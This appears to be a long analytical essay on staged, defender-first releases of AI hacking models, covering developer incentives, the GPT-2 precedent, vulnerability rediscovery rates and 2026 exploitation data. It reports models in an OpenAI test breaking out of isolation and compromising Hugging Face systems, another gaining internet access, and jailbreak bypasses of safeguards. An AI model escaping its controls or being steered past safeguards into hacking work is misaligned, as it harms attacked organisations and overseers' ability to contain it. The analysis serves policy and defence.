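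A stronger model may also help defenders less than the last one did. By November, maintainers had yet to patch almost 4,500 flaws reported by Anthropic alone, and a better bug-finder would add to that backlog. Brockman replies that newer models can also write safer code and help prove mathematically that software is secure. That is a good reason to train models for repair, but a weaker one to train them to find zero-days and chain exploits, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Defenders do, however, use exploits to check whether a flaw matters.

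OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that the company's models' score on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and that the company expected the trend to continue. OpenAI kept training despite this warning. Hacking skill comes partly from general improvements in coding, so stopping would have meant giving up much of its main business. Helping defenders therefore can't have been the only reason to carry on.

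### The charge of rationalising

Anthropic and OpenAI can each justify a release by saying that the other will soon have the same capability, and both can say this about Z.ai. Each is right about the others, but the capability would arrive later if all of them held back. When every company goes ahead for this reason, their decisions help make the prediction true.

The companies have nearly conceded this. In its October paper, OpenAI calls for collective action among leading labs to pace development and promises detailed proposals. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported in June that Anthropic was advocating a global, synchronised way to slow frontier AI, and that it was also preparing for a possible stock market listing.

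The developer also chooses the tests, decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and earns money if it decides they are. An opinion piece in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, welcomed the companies' programmes but argued that firms are "incentivized to limit liability and blowback", which is a different aim from securing a country. Even a developer that judges honestly can be wrong. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks.

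The companies also have products to sell. The programmer and blogger jyn thinks Glasswing and Daybreak have done a lot of good, but finds it "a little bit sketchy at best" that both became products after the initial funding. According to *Behold Mythos!*, some observers see Anthropic's emphasis on danger as a way to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology. Brockman's essay gives defenders ten steps, the second of which is to start using OpenAI's Codex or a similar tool, though he says competitors' products would also work.

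Paying customers also tend to benefit first. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that restricting access is practical, but objects that it protects companies that can afford expensive contracts while leaving independent maintainers "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools".

Finally, the restricted stage can look like the first step of an ordinary product launch. Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale nine weeks after announcing Glasswing. OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra, giving it to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on 3 September and promising it to ordinary subscribers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the head start ended when anyone could buy the model, defenders would have had less time with Astra than most maintainers need to write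 a patch.

But in both cases the public version came with blocks on hacking work. If those blocks hold, the company is selling the model without the dangerous skill, and defenders keep their head start. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight would have a 51% chance of getting at least one answer. Besides the model's refusals, OpenAI uses separate classifiers and watches accounts for patterns of abuse.

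A sincere company and a cynical one would both give the capability to a small group of defenders first, since that protects people and attracts attention. Their motives can be told apart only when safety and sales conflict, which happened at least twice in 2026.

### Eighteen days in May and June

Anthropic's public position on general release changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said or did |
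|---|---|
| 7 April | It has no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available |
| 22 May | No company has strong enough safeguards, but it hopes for a general release "in the near future" |
| 2 June | It and, to its knowledge, all other developers have "yet to develop" such safeguards |
| 9 June | It puts Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, on general sale |

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it had been improving its safeguards for months and now considered them robust enough. New classifiers detected requests about hacking and routed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and over 1,000 hours of attempts had produced none. But it also disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one during brief testing.

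Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic began selling a public version less than three months after finding no safeguards sufficient. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, recalled that the company had first deemed the model too dangerous to release. Semafor said the big question was whether the guardrails would withstand the attackers Anthropic's own warnings would attract. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered access suspended after learning of a bypass.

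Anthropic's best defence is its statement of 2 June that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5 gave up much of the precision. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described it as a version that would be blocked from all cybersecurity tasks. Dianne Penn, head of product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected some legitimate security work to end up with Opus 4.8 as well. On this reading, Anthropic hadn't yet made safeguards that were both strong and precise, but had found a cruder solution that let it sell everything except the hacking capability. *Behold Mythos!* described the split between two versions as reasonable while security teams continued their work.

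That explanation is plausible, but the statements of May and June gave readers no reason to expect it. Some of the testing was probably under way when Anthropic wrote that the safeguards did not exist. Either its statements were overcautious, or it reached its final judgement in a few days. An outsider can't tell which, because Anthropic had not published what result would count as good enough.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry. Fable 5 was its most expensive release, at twice the price of its Opus models. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 severe flaws reported to them. The episode is therefore better evidence that the decision was rushed than that the release was reckless.

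### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that a developer will accept losses for safety. In the summer of 2026, models in one of its internal hacking tests broke through the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. Then on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" hacking rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own rules required.

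OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI wrote that the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

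Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking skill. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused a second time, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the controls that followed, including a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

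A company that treated defence purely as a sales pitch would have avoided these pauses if it could. Still, they are evidence against only part of the charge. They mainly addressed the danger that a model would escape OpenAI's control, which threatens the company directly, and less the danger that attackers elsewhere would catch up. They also changed when OpenAI released Astra without putting the release itself in doubt. By 10 August, three weeks before it announced that the safeguards were adequate, the company had said it would eventually release the model. On the same day it expanded Daybreak and added GPT-5.6-Cyber, while acknowledging that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks. That was consistent with its rules, because it had rated the older model below Critical, but it was hardly a general slowdown.

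The pauses did not stop anyone else either. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at about the time OpenAI restarted its largest run. This supports the developers' claim that one company can't hold back the capability alone, at least by pausing for a few weeks.

Longer delays would also hurt defenders. Jyn argues that banning access to Mythos or Astra would "actively make things worse" by taking away defenders' most powerful tool when they most need it. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, likens restricted access to a quarantine and warns that a head start "means nothing if squandered". It recommends that developers turn the models into usable tools and distribute them widely. On the day it launched Astra, OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders such as water utilities and local governments, many of which have little money or staff. The subsidy should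 help them and also bring OpenAI new users.

Like the weekly penalty in Landolt and colleagues' game, this loss to defenders weighs against a long delay in releasing an existing model. It is a poor argument for training a new one, because defenders lose nothing if the model is never built, unless an attacker builds it first.

### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had tried a staged release before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It feared people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI planned to publish larger versions one at a time, and use the months between releases to study misuse and let outside researchers test the model.

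Others soon copied it. A student in Munich said in June that he had trained his own version, then decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI. In August, two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of the full-size model, which took about $50,000 worth of computing. They argued that others could do the same, and that such models were useful for detecting machine-written text. They justified an immediate release with the same prediction that OpenAI had used to plan a gradual one, namely that others would soon have the capability.

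Their copy came out 27 weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI published its own full model after 38 weeks. The restriction therefore limited access to this kind of model for only the first 27 weeks, since people could download a similar one during the last 11.

The interval did produce useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. Stories from the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and those from the next largest version scored 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Its software for detecting text from that model was correct about 95% of the time. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

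Nobody knows whether the staged release prevented harm, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much. People also had nothing like a patch to install while they waited. Hacking models differ in both respects, so the low level of misuse in 2019 is weak evidence about them. The practice of measuring something between stages and explaining how the result affected the decision still applies. But caution over release did not slow training. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, and sold access to it.

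### Tests an outsider can apply

An outsider can't read a company's motives but can check whether it has given up some of its freedom to decide as it likes.

The first thing to check is the developer's conditions for wider access, which it should publish before the release. When OpenAI announced its plans for Astra, it told Fortune (2026) that it would expand access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". Nobody outside the company can check whether that condition has been met. A usable condition would name a test, a score and who runs the test. For example, the developer could promise to admit the next group only if an outside team fails to get a working exploit past the safeguards in 500 hours.

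Another test is whether the length of the window depends on the progress of repairs. A developer that is sincere about defence might open access when users have installed fixes for half of the confirmed severe flaws, or when attackers can download an equivalent model, whichever comes first. The second condition matters because some flaws will never be fixed, and waiting for them would only keep the model from other defenders. A date chosen for a product launch is a bad sign if the company can't say how many flaws will still be unfixed that day. Z.ai's two-week window for GLM-5.3 was clear but had no stated connection to the number of patches its partners had shipped.

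Outside review counts only if the reviewers can affect the result. They need enough time, a version of the model without safeguards for comparison, and the right to publish what they find. AISI's brief test of Fable 5 found a possible weakness, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it, but the company alone decided whether the weakness was serious enough to delay the launch. Security firms that sell products based on the model are poor substitutes for an independent institute. The same caution applies to OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that urges governments to expand trusted access faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and many security vendors signed it, and most of them would gain customers from faster expansion.

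The hardest test is whether the developer has named a result that would make it withhold the model. OpenAI's rules come closest, since a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards before release, but this only delays release until OpenAI is satisfied. A developer would make a firmer commitment by promising that if two independent teams bypass the model's safeguards within a month, it will keep the model in-house and share only the model's findings.

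The developer could also promise not to start training its next model until maintainers have dealt with a stated share of the flaws its current model has found. If it believes that only its rivals prevent it from waiting, it could offer to wait for as long as they do, and name the rivals and the evidence it would accept that they are waiting.

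## Checking whether attacks rose or fell

To judge whether a defender-first release reduced attacks, outsiders need to know how many attacks would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. If attacks rise by 10% in the year after the release, it may still have worked, because they might otherwise have risen by 40%. If attacks fall, the reason may be that the police arrested a ransomware gang. Every estimate must therefore use a substitute, such as the number of attacks in an earlier year or on a set of programs that nobody scanned.

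### How often two people find the same flaw

In Rescorla's inequality, p is the chance that someone else will find the same flaw. Two teams tried to measure p in 2017, using very different data.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had held between 2002 and 2016. They found that after a year, other people had discovered and made public about 5.7% of a given stock of the underlying flaws. CyberScoop gives RAND's rate as 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

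RAND could count a flaw as rediscovered only once it became public, so its count would miss a criminal who found the same flaw and kept quiet. RAND had wanted data on rival groups' stocks of flaws but couldn't get it, according to a passage that Flashpoint quotes. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that RAND's dataset is small and may be unusual.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used bug reports instead. They collected 2,679 mostly serious flaws and found that a second, independent finder had also reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for the two browsers in the dataset. Herr and colleagues corrected those rates after learning that many of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's own fuzzers or from one person reporting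 twice.

Their method probably still undercounts, because few people report a flaw once a patch is out and because record-keeping is poor. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

| Study | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Someone else made a privately held flaw public | 5.7% in a year |
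| Herr and colleagues, all software | A second finder reported the flaw | 12.7% |
| Chrome only | As above | 10.8% |
| Firefox only | As above | 14.0% |
| Android only | As above | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL only | As above | 3.5% (2 of 57) |

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) found similar rediscovery rates in a larger study of Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* reports rates of about 4% to 12%, depending on the browser and whether the flaw was in a finished release or a test version. Rediscoveries were concentrated in the first few days and then declined slowly, which suggests that a limited number of flaws are easy to find and many others can stay hidden for years.

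They also found that attackers exploit different flaws from those honest outsiders report. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 25.8% of outsiders' reports. They could identify only 18 exploited flaws in Firefox and 37 in Chromium, so the comparison is rough. But the difference means that the overlap between two honest finders may be a poor guide to the overlap between a defender and an attacker.

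*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined seven and a half years of OpenBSD's code and found that 62% of the reported flaws had been there from the start. It also found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which these older flaws were reported fell over time, which suggests that finders were using up the supply. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the study to 22 years and also found that OpenBSD becomes more secure with age. A shrinking supply should raise the rediscovery rate, but neither study measured that rate. Decades of searching also missed the flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD.

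### What AI does to the rate

These estimates all come from a time when people did most of the searching. Two similar models may be more likely than two people to look in the same places, because people bring different habits to the same code.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested this in May with six bugs linked to Mythos. Each model got three attempts at each bug, and an attempt succeeded only if the model identified the assigned bug and its cause. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2, an older open-weight model, found none. The test's designers chose code they knew was faulty, which made finding three of the six bugs much easier than finding half of all flaws in a year. Still, the results show that one company's model can find a flaw within weeks of another company's model finding it.

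Different groups also find the same flaws outside tests. OpenAI reported that its Codex Security tool had independently found four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a small program used in many home routers. Anthropic lists two of those four among its own discoveries.

For Glasswing, the count of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger doesn't measure how often outsiders rediscover flaws. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. The count rose from two in September to 1,654 by November 2026 (1,670 by another count in the same VulnCheck article) because Anthropic cleaned up its records. VulnCheck took the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. This misreading resembles the mistake that Herr and colleagues had to correct in 2017.

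The duplicates are still weak evidence that an attacker with a similar model might find the same bugs Claude did. They make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries, so Claude often found the same bug twice, though some duplicates may only be two descriptions of one crash.

Rediscoveries by outsiders are mostly hidden among the 419 findings marked "withdrawn", a label that covers flaws that were already known, retracted findings and entries that Anthropic only edited. Better evidence comes from the 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which Garrity counted in September. In one case from June, the security company Aisle had found and fixed an OpenSSL bug first, according to VulnCheck. If all 18 are among the 202 flaws that the ledger then listed as fixed, they make up about 9%, which is close to the older human rates. But that group includes only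 flaws that someone fixed, so we can infer little from the percentage about the thousands still waiting.

### A thousand fixes at two rates

Suppose defenders fix 1,000 vulnerabilities. Without the fixes, attackers would find a constant share of those they hadn't yet found each year, either 5% (close to RAND's figure) or 50% (a guess at the rate if AI searching were widespread).

The fixes also lead to some attacks on people who haven't installed them. VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 shows about 14 newly exploited flaws for every 1,000 published. Attackers were first seen using about 11 of those 14 after publication. The last row below treats those 11 as the harm from publishing 1,000 fixes.

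| | 5% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws attackers would find in the first year | 50 | 500 |
| Flaws attackers would find within five years | 226 | 969 |
| Fixes that prevent nothing in the first year | At least 950 | At least 500 |
| Share of first-year finds that attackers must use for the fixes to break even | 22% | 2% |

At the lower rate, the fixes reduce the number of exploited flaws in the first year only if attackers would have used more than about a fifth of the flaws they found. At the higher rate, that threshold is one in 45. Over five years, the threshold at the lower rate drops to about 5%. The true thresholds are probably lower in every case, because an attacker with a zero-day can hit every user, while one who works from a patch can hit only those who haven't installed it.

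The rate for attackers is also likely to rise when the head start ends, perhaps from about 5% to closer to 50% once they have a good model. Most of the benefit of a fix made during the head start would then come afterwards, so counting attacks during the head start would miss most of that benefit.

### Exploited vulnerabilities in 2026

VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. By November, two of the 442 CVEs VulnCheck had traced to Anthropic were on the list. One is in Ghost, a publishing platform, and lets an attacker read a site's database without logging in.

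Two exploited CVEs is about what we should expect from any 442 recent ones, so the count does little to support Garrity's view that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited roughly 200 within 31 days. VulnCheck's ratios imply that about 35,000 were published in that period, so the early rate was about 0.6%, or two to three out of 442. Many of Anthropic's had been public for longer than a month, so the expected number is somewhat higher, but the difference is too small to mean much. In July, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same as for vulnerabilities in general.

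The low number also can't show how much harm the fixes prevented, because the list doesn't separate flaws that defenders fixed just in time to prevent an attack from flaws that no attacker was interested in.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities across all software, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published CVEs grew by 45%. The table below uses the report's breakdown to compare the 495 with half of the total for 2025.

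| First evidence of attack | 2025, average half-year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day the CVE came out | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days after | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days after | 114 | 156 |
| More than a year after | 160 | 148 |
| Total | 442 | 495 |

The first row is the closest figure here to a count of zero-day use, but it is imperfect because a CVE is sometimes published after the patch. The count fell slightly, and its share of the total fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. That drop only reversed the previous year's rise, since *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) put the 2024 share at 23.6%.

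The second row nearly doubled, and the median time from publication to known attack fell from 120 days to 80. Faster patch diffing would produce this pattern. But when Garrity grouped flaws by the date of their CVE instead of the date of the first known attack, he found little change. About 200 of the newest flaws came under attack within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. These counts appear to cover the same half of each year.

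Attackers were also speeding up before Glasswing. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed severe flaws rose from 71 cases in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Fast attacks have continued since Glasswing, and Cisco Talos describes large-scale attacks on two WordPress flaws only three days after disclosure. Comparing 2026 with 2024 would mean wrongly blaming Glasswing for a trend that had already begun.

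A more basic limitation of the half-year figures is that they stop at the end of June, only 12 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and two months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. They show no clear sign that the first wave of fixes set off a wave of attacks, but they end too early to show what attackers do once they have the same capability.

### Intrusions run by AI

Lists of exploited flaws leave out attackers who use AI to break in by ordinary means. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, mostly with standard security tools.

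In the two 2026 cases already discussed, the Ethiopian attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the apparently AI-assisted PHP2Shell campaign involved a new flaw. OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, but no attacker directed them.

Where the attackers' models are known, they were closed models on general sale, weaker than Mythos Preview. Neither case involved a model from a defender-first programme. This is mildly reassuring about misuse of partners' accounts, but the sample is badly skewed towards closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI can read the logs of their own services, whereas a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server leaves no record with Z.ai. An investigator who can examine only the victim's machines often can't tell which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. As attackers move to open-weight models, documented cases could therefore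 fall even as the actual number rises.

### Three explanations for a quiet record

These figures do not show the surge in new zero-day attacks that April's warnings suggested. One explanation is that defenders closed the flaws before attackers reached them. Mosk found that attackers had exploited a smaller share of the flaws at firms with early access, which fits this explanation. But maintainers had patched so few of Anthropic's open-source findings by the autumn that those fixes can hardly explain the lack of a surge across all software.

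Another explanation is that attackers didn't need new flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that old, unpatched flaws give criminals enough to exploit and that they won't do extra work unless forced to. He has seen good evidence of attackers using AI to polish phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of an attack, but little sign that using it to create zero-days is becoming normal. The table above partly supports him, since 30% of the newly exploited flaws had been public for over a year.

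His argument is weaker for ransomware. According to VulnCheck (2026), 56.4% of the 2025 CVEs linked to ransomware were first discovered because attackers were already using them as zero-days. This figure counts flaws rather than attacks, and attackers can use one old flaw in thousands of break-ins. Still, it shows that some criminals find zero-days worth having. Ablon and Bogart point out that attackers have little choice but to use them against organisations that patch quickly.

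The attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces months or years after a CVE is published. Careful groups can stay hidden even longer. At RAND's rate, if a spy agency had found 100 zero-days in May 2026 and used them sparingly, others would have exposed only three or four of them by December.

| Explanation | Zero-day attacks on scanned and unscanned projects | What investigators find when they look again in a year |
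|---|---|---|
| Defence worked | They fall in scanned projects compared with unscanned ones | Few earlier attacks that nobody had noticed |
| Attackers didn't need new flaws | They stay much the same in both | Few unnoticed zero-day attacks, but many that used old flaws |
| Nobody has seen the attacks yet | No reliable difference so far | Many zero-day attacks that began in 2026 |

All three explanations could be true, each for different attackers. Another, simpler explanation for the months before September is that most attackers didn't yet have a model good enough to change anything.

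### Comparisons that could separate them

The most direct test would compare projects that Anthropic scanned with similar ones that it didn't. It would need the dates of each scan, each fix, and the first attack on each exploited flaw, plus an estimate of each project's users. Anthropic chose important projects, which attackers also prefer, so the test should compare the change in the number of attacks on each group rather than the total.

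Even with perfect data, there may be too few attacks to tell whether scanning reduced them. Suppose the scanned projects would have suffered 20 zero-day attacks in a year and the scan cut this to 10. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so researchers could mistake a real halving for luck. They would need several years of data, or a more common event to count.

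Rediscovery is more common, and Anthropic already has most of the data needed to measure it. Its ledger contains thousands of dated hashes for flaws it has found but not yet published. When someone else reports one of these flaws, that counts as a rediscovery, and the hash date makes it possible to calculate the delay. Anthropic would only have to separate "already known" from its other reasons for withdrawing a finding, and publish the delay for each rediscovered flaw. This would give the first good estimate of p for AI, although it would miss rediscoveries that attackers keep secret.

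Anthropic could also learn more by randomizing the order in which it reports equally severe findings. It has more findings than reviewers can handle, so some maintainers have to wait anyway. With a random order, the flaws reported early and those reported late would otherwise differ only by chance, so a difference in later attacks too large to be chance could be attributed to the timing of the reports. Anthropic could randomize the order in which OSS Scanner takes on new projects for the same reason. Urgent findings should still be reported first.

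Researchers could compare the number of attacks before and after the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and of Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November. They would need monthly counts by the date of the first attack, because discovery can come much later. They would also have to allow for the growth in published flaws. Epoch AI limits its count of severe CVEs to 21 well-known organisations to keep out noisy reports, and a count of attacks could do the same. The test would be more convincing if it compared attacks that GLM-5.3 makes easier, such as exploits built from recent browser fixes, with attacks that it barely affects, such as the use of stolen passwords. If only the first kind jumps in September, the model is a likely cause.

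Researchers could test Sanabria's explanation by comparing organisations that patch within days with those that take months. If old flaws are all that attackers need, the slow organisations will suffer most of the break-ins, and zero-day attacks should increase first against the fast ones, where the old flaws are gone. Insurers and the firms that investigate break-ins have the necessary records, including how each attacker got in, but seldom share them.

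Finding attacks that nobody noticed at the time requires old evidence. When a maintainer publishes a fix, a cloud company can search its stored logs for earlier attempts to exploit the same flaw. Many organisations delete their logs after a few months, so those that want to know in 2027 whether attackers were using zero-days in autumn 2026 need to keep their current logs until then.
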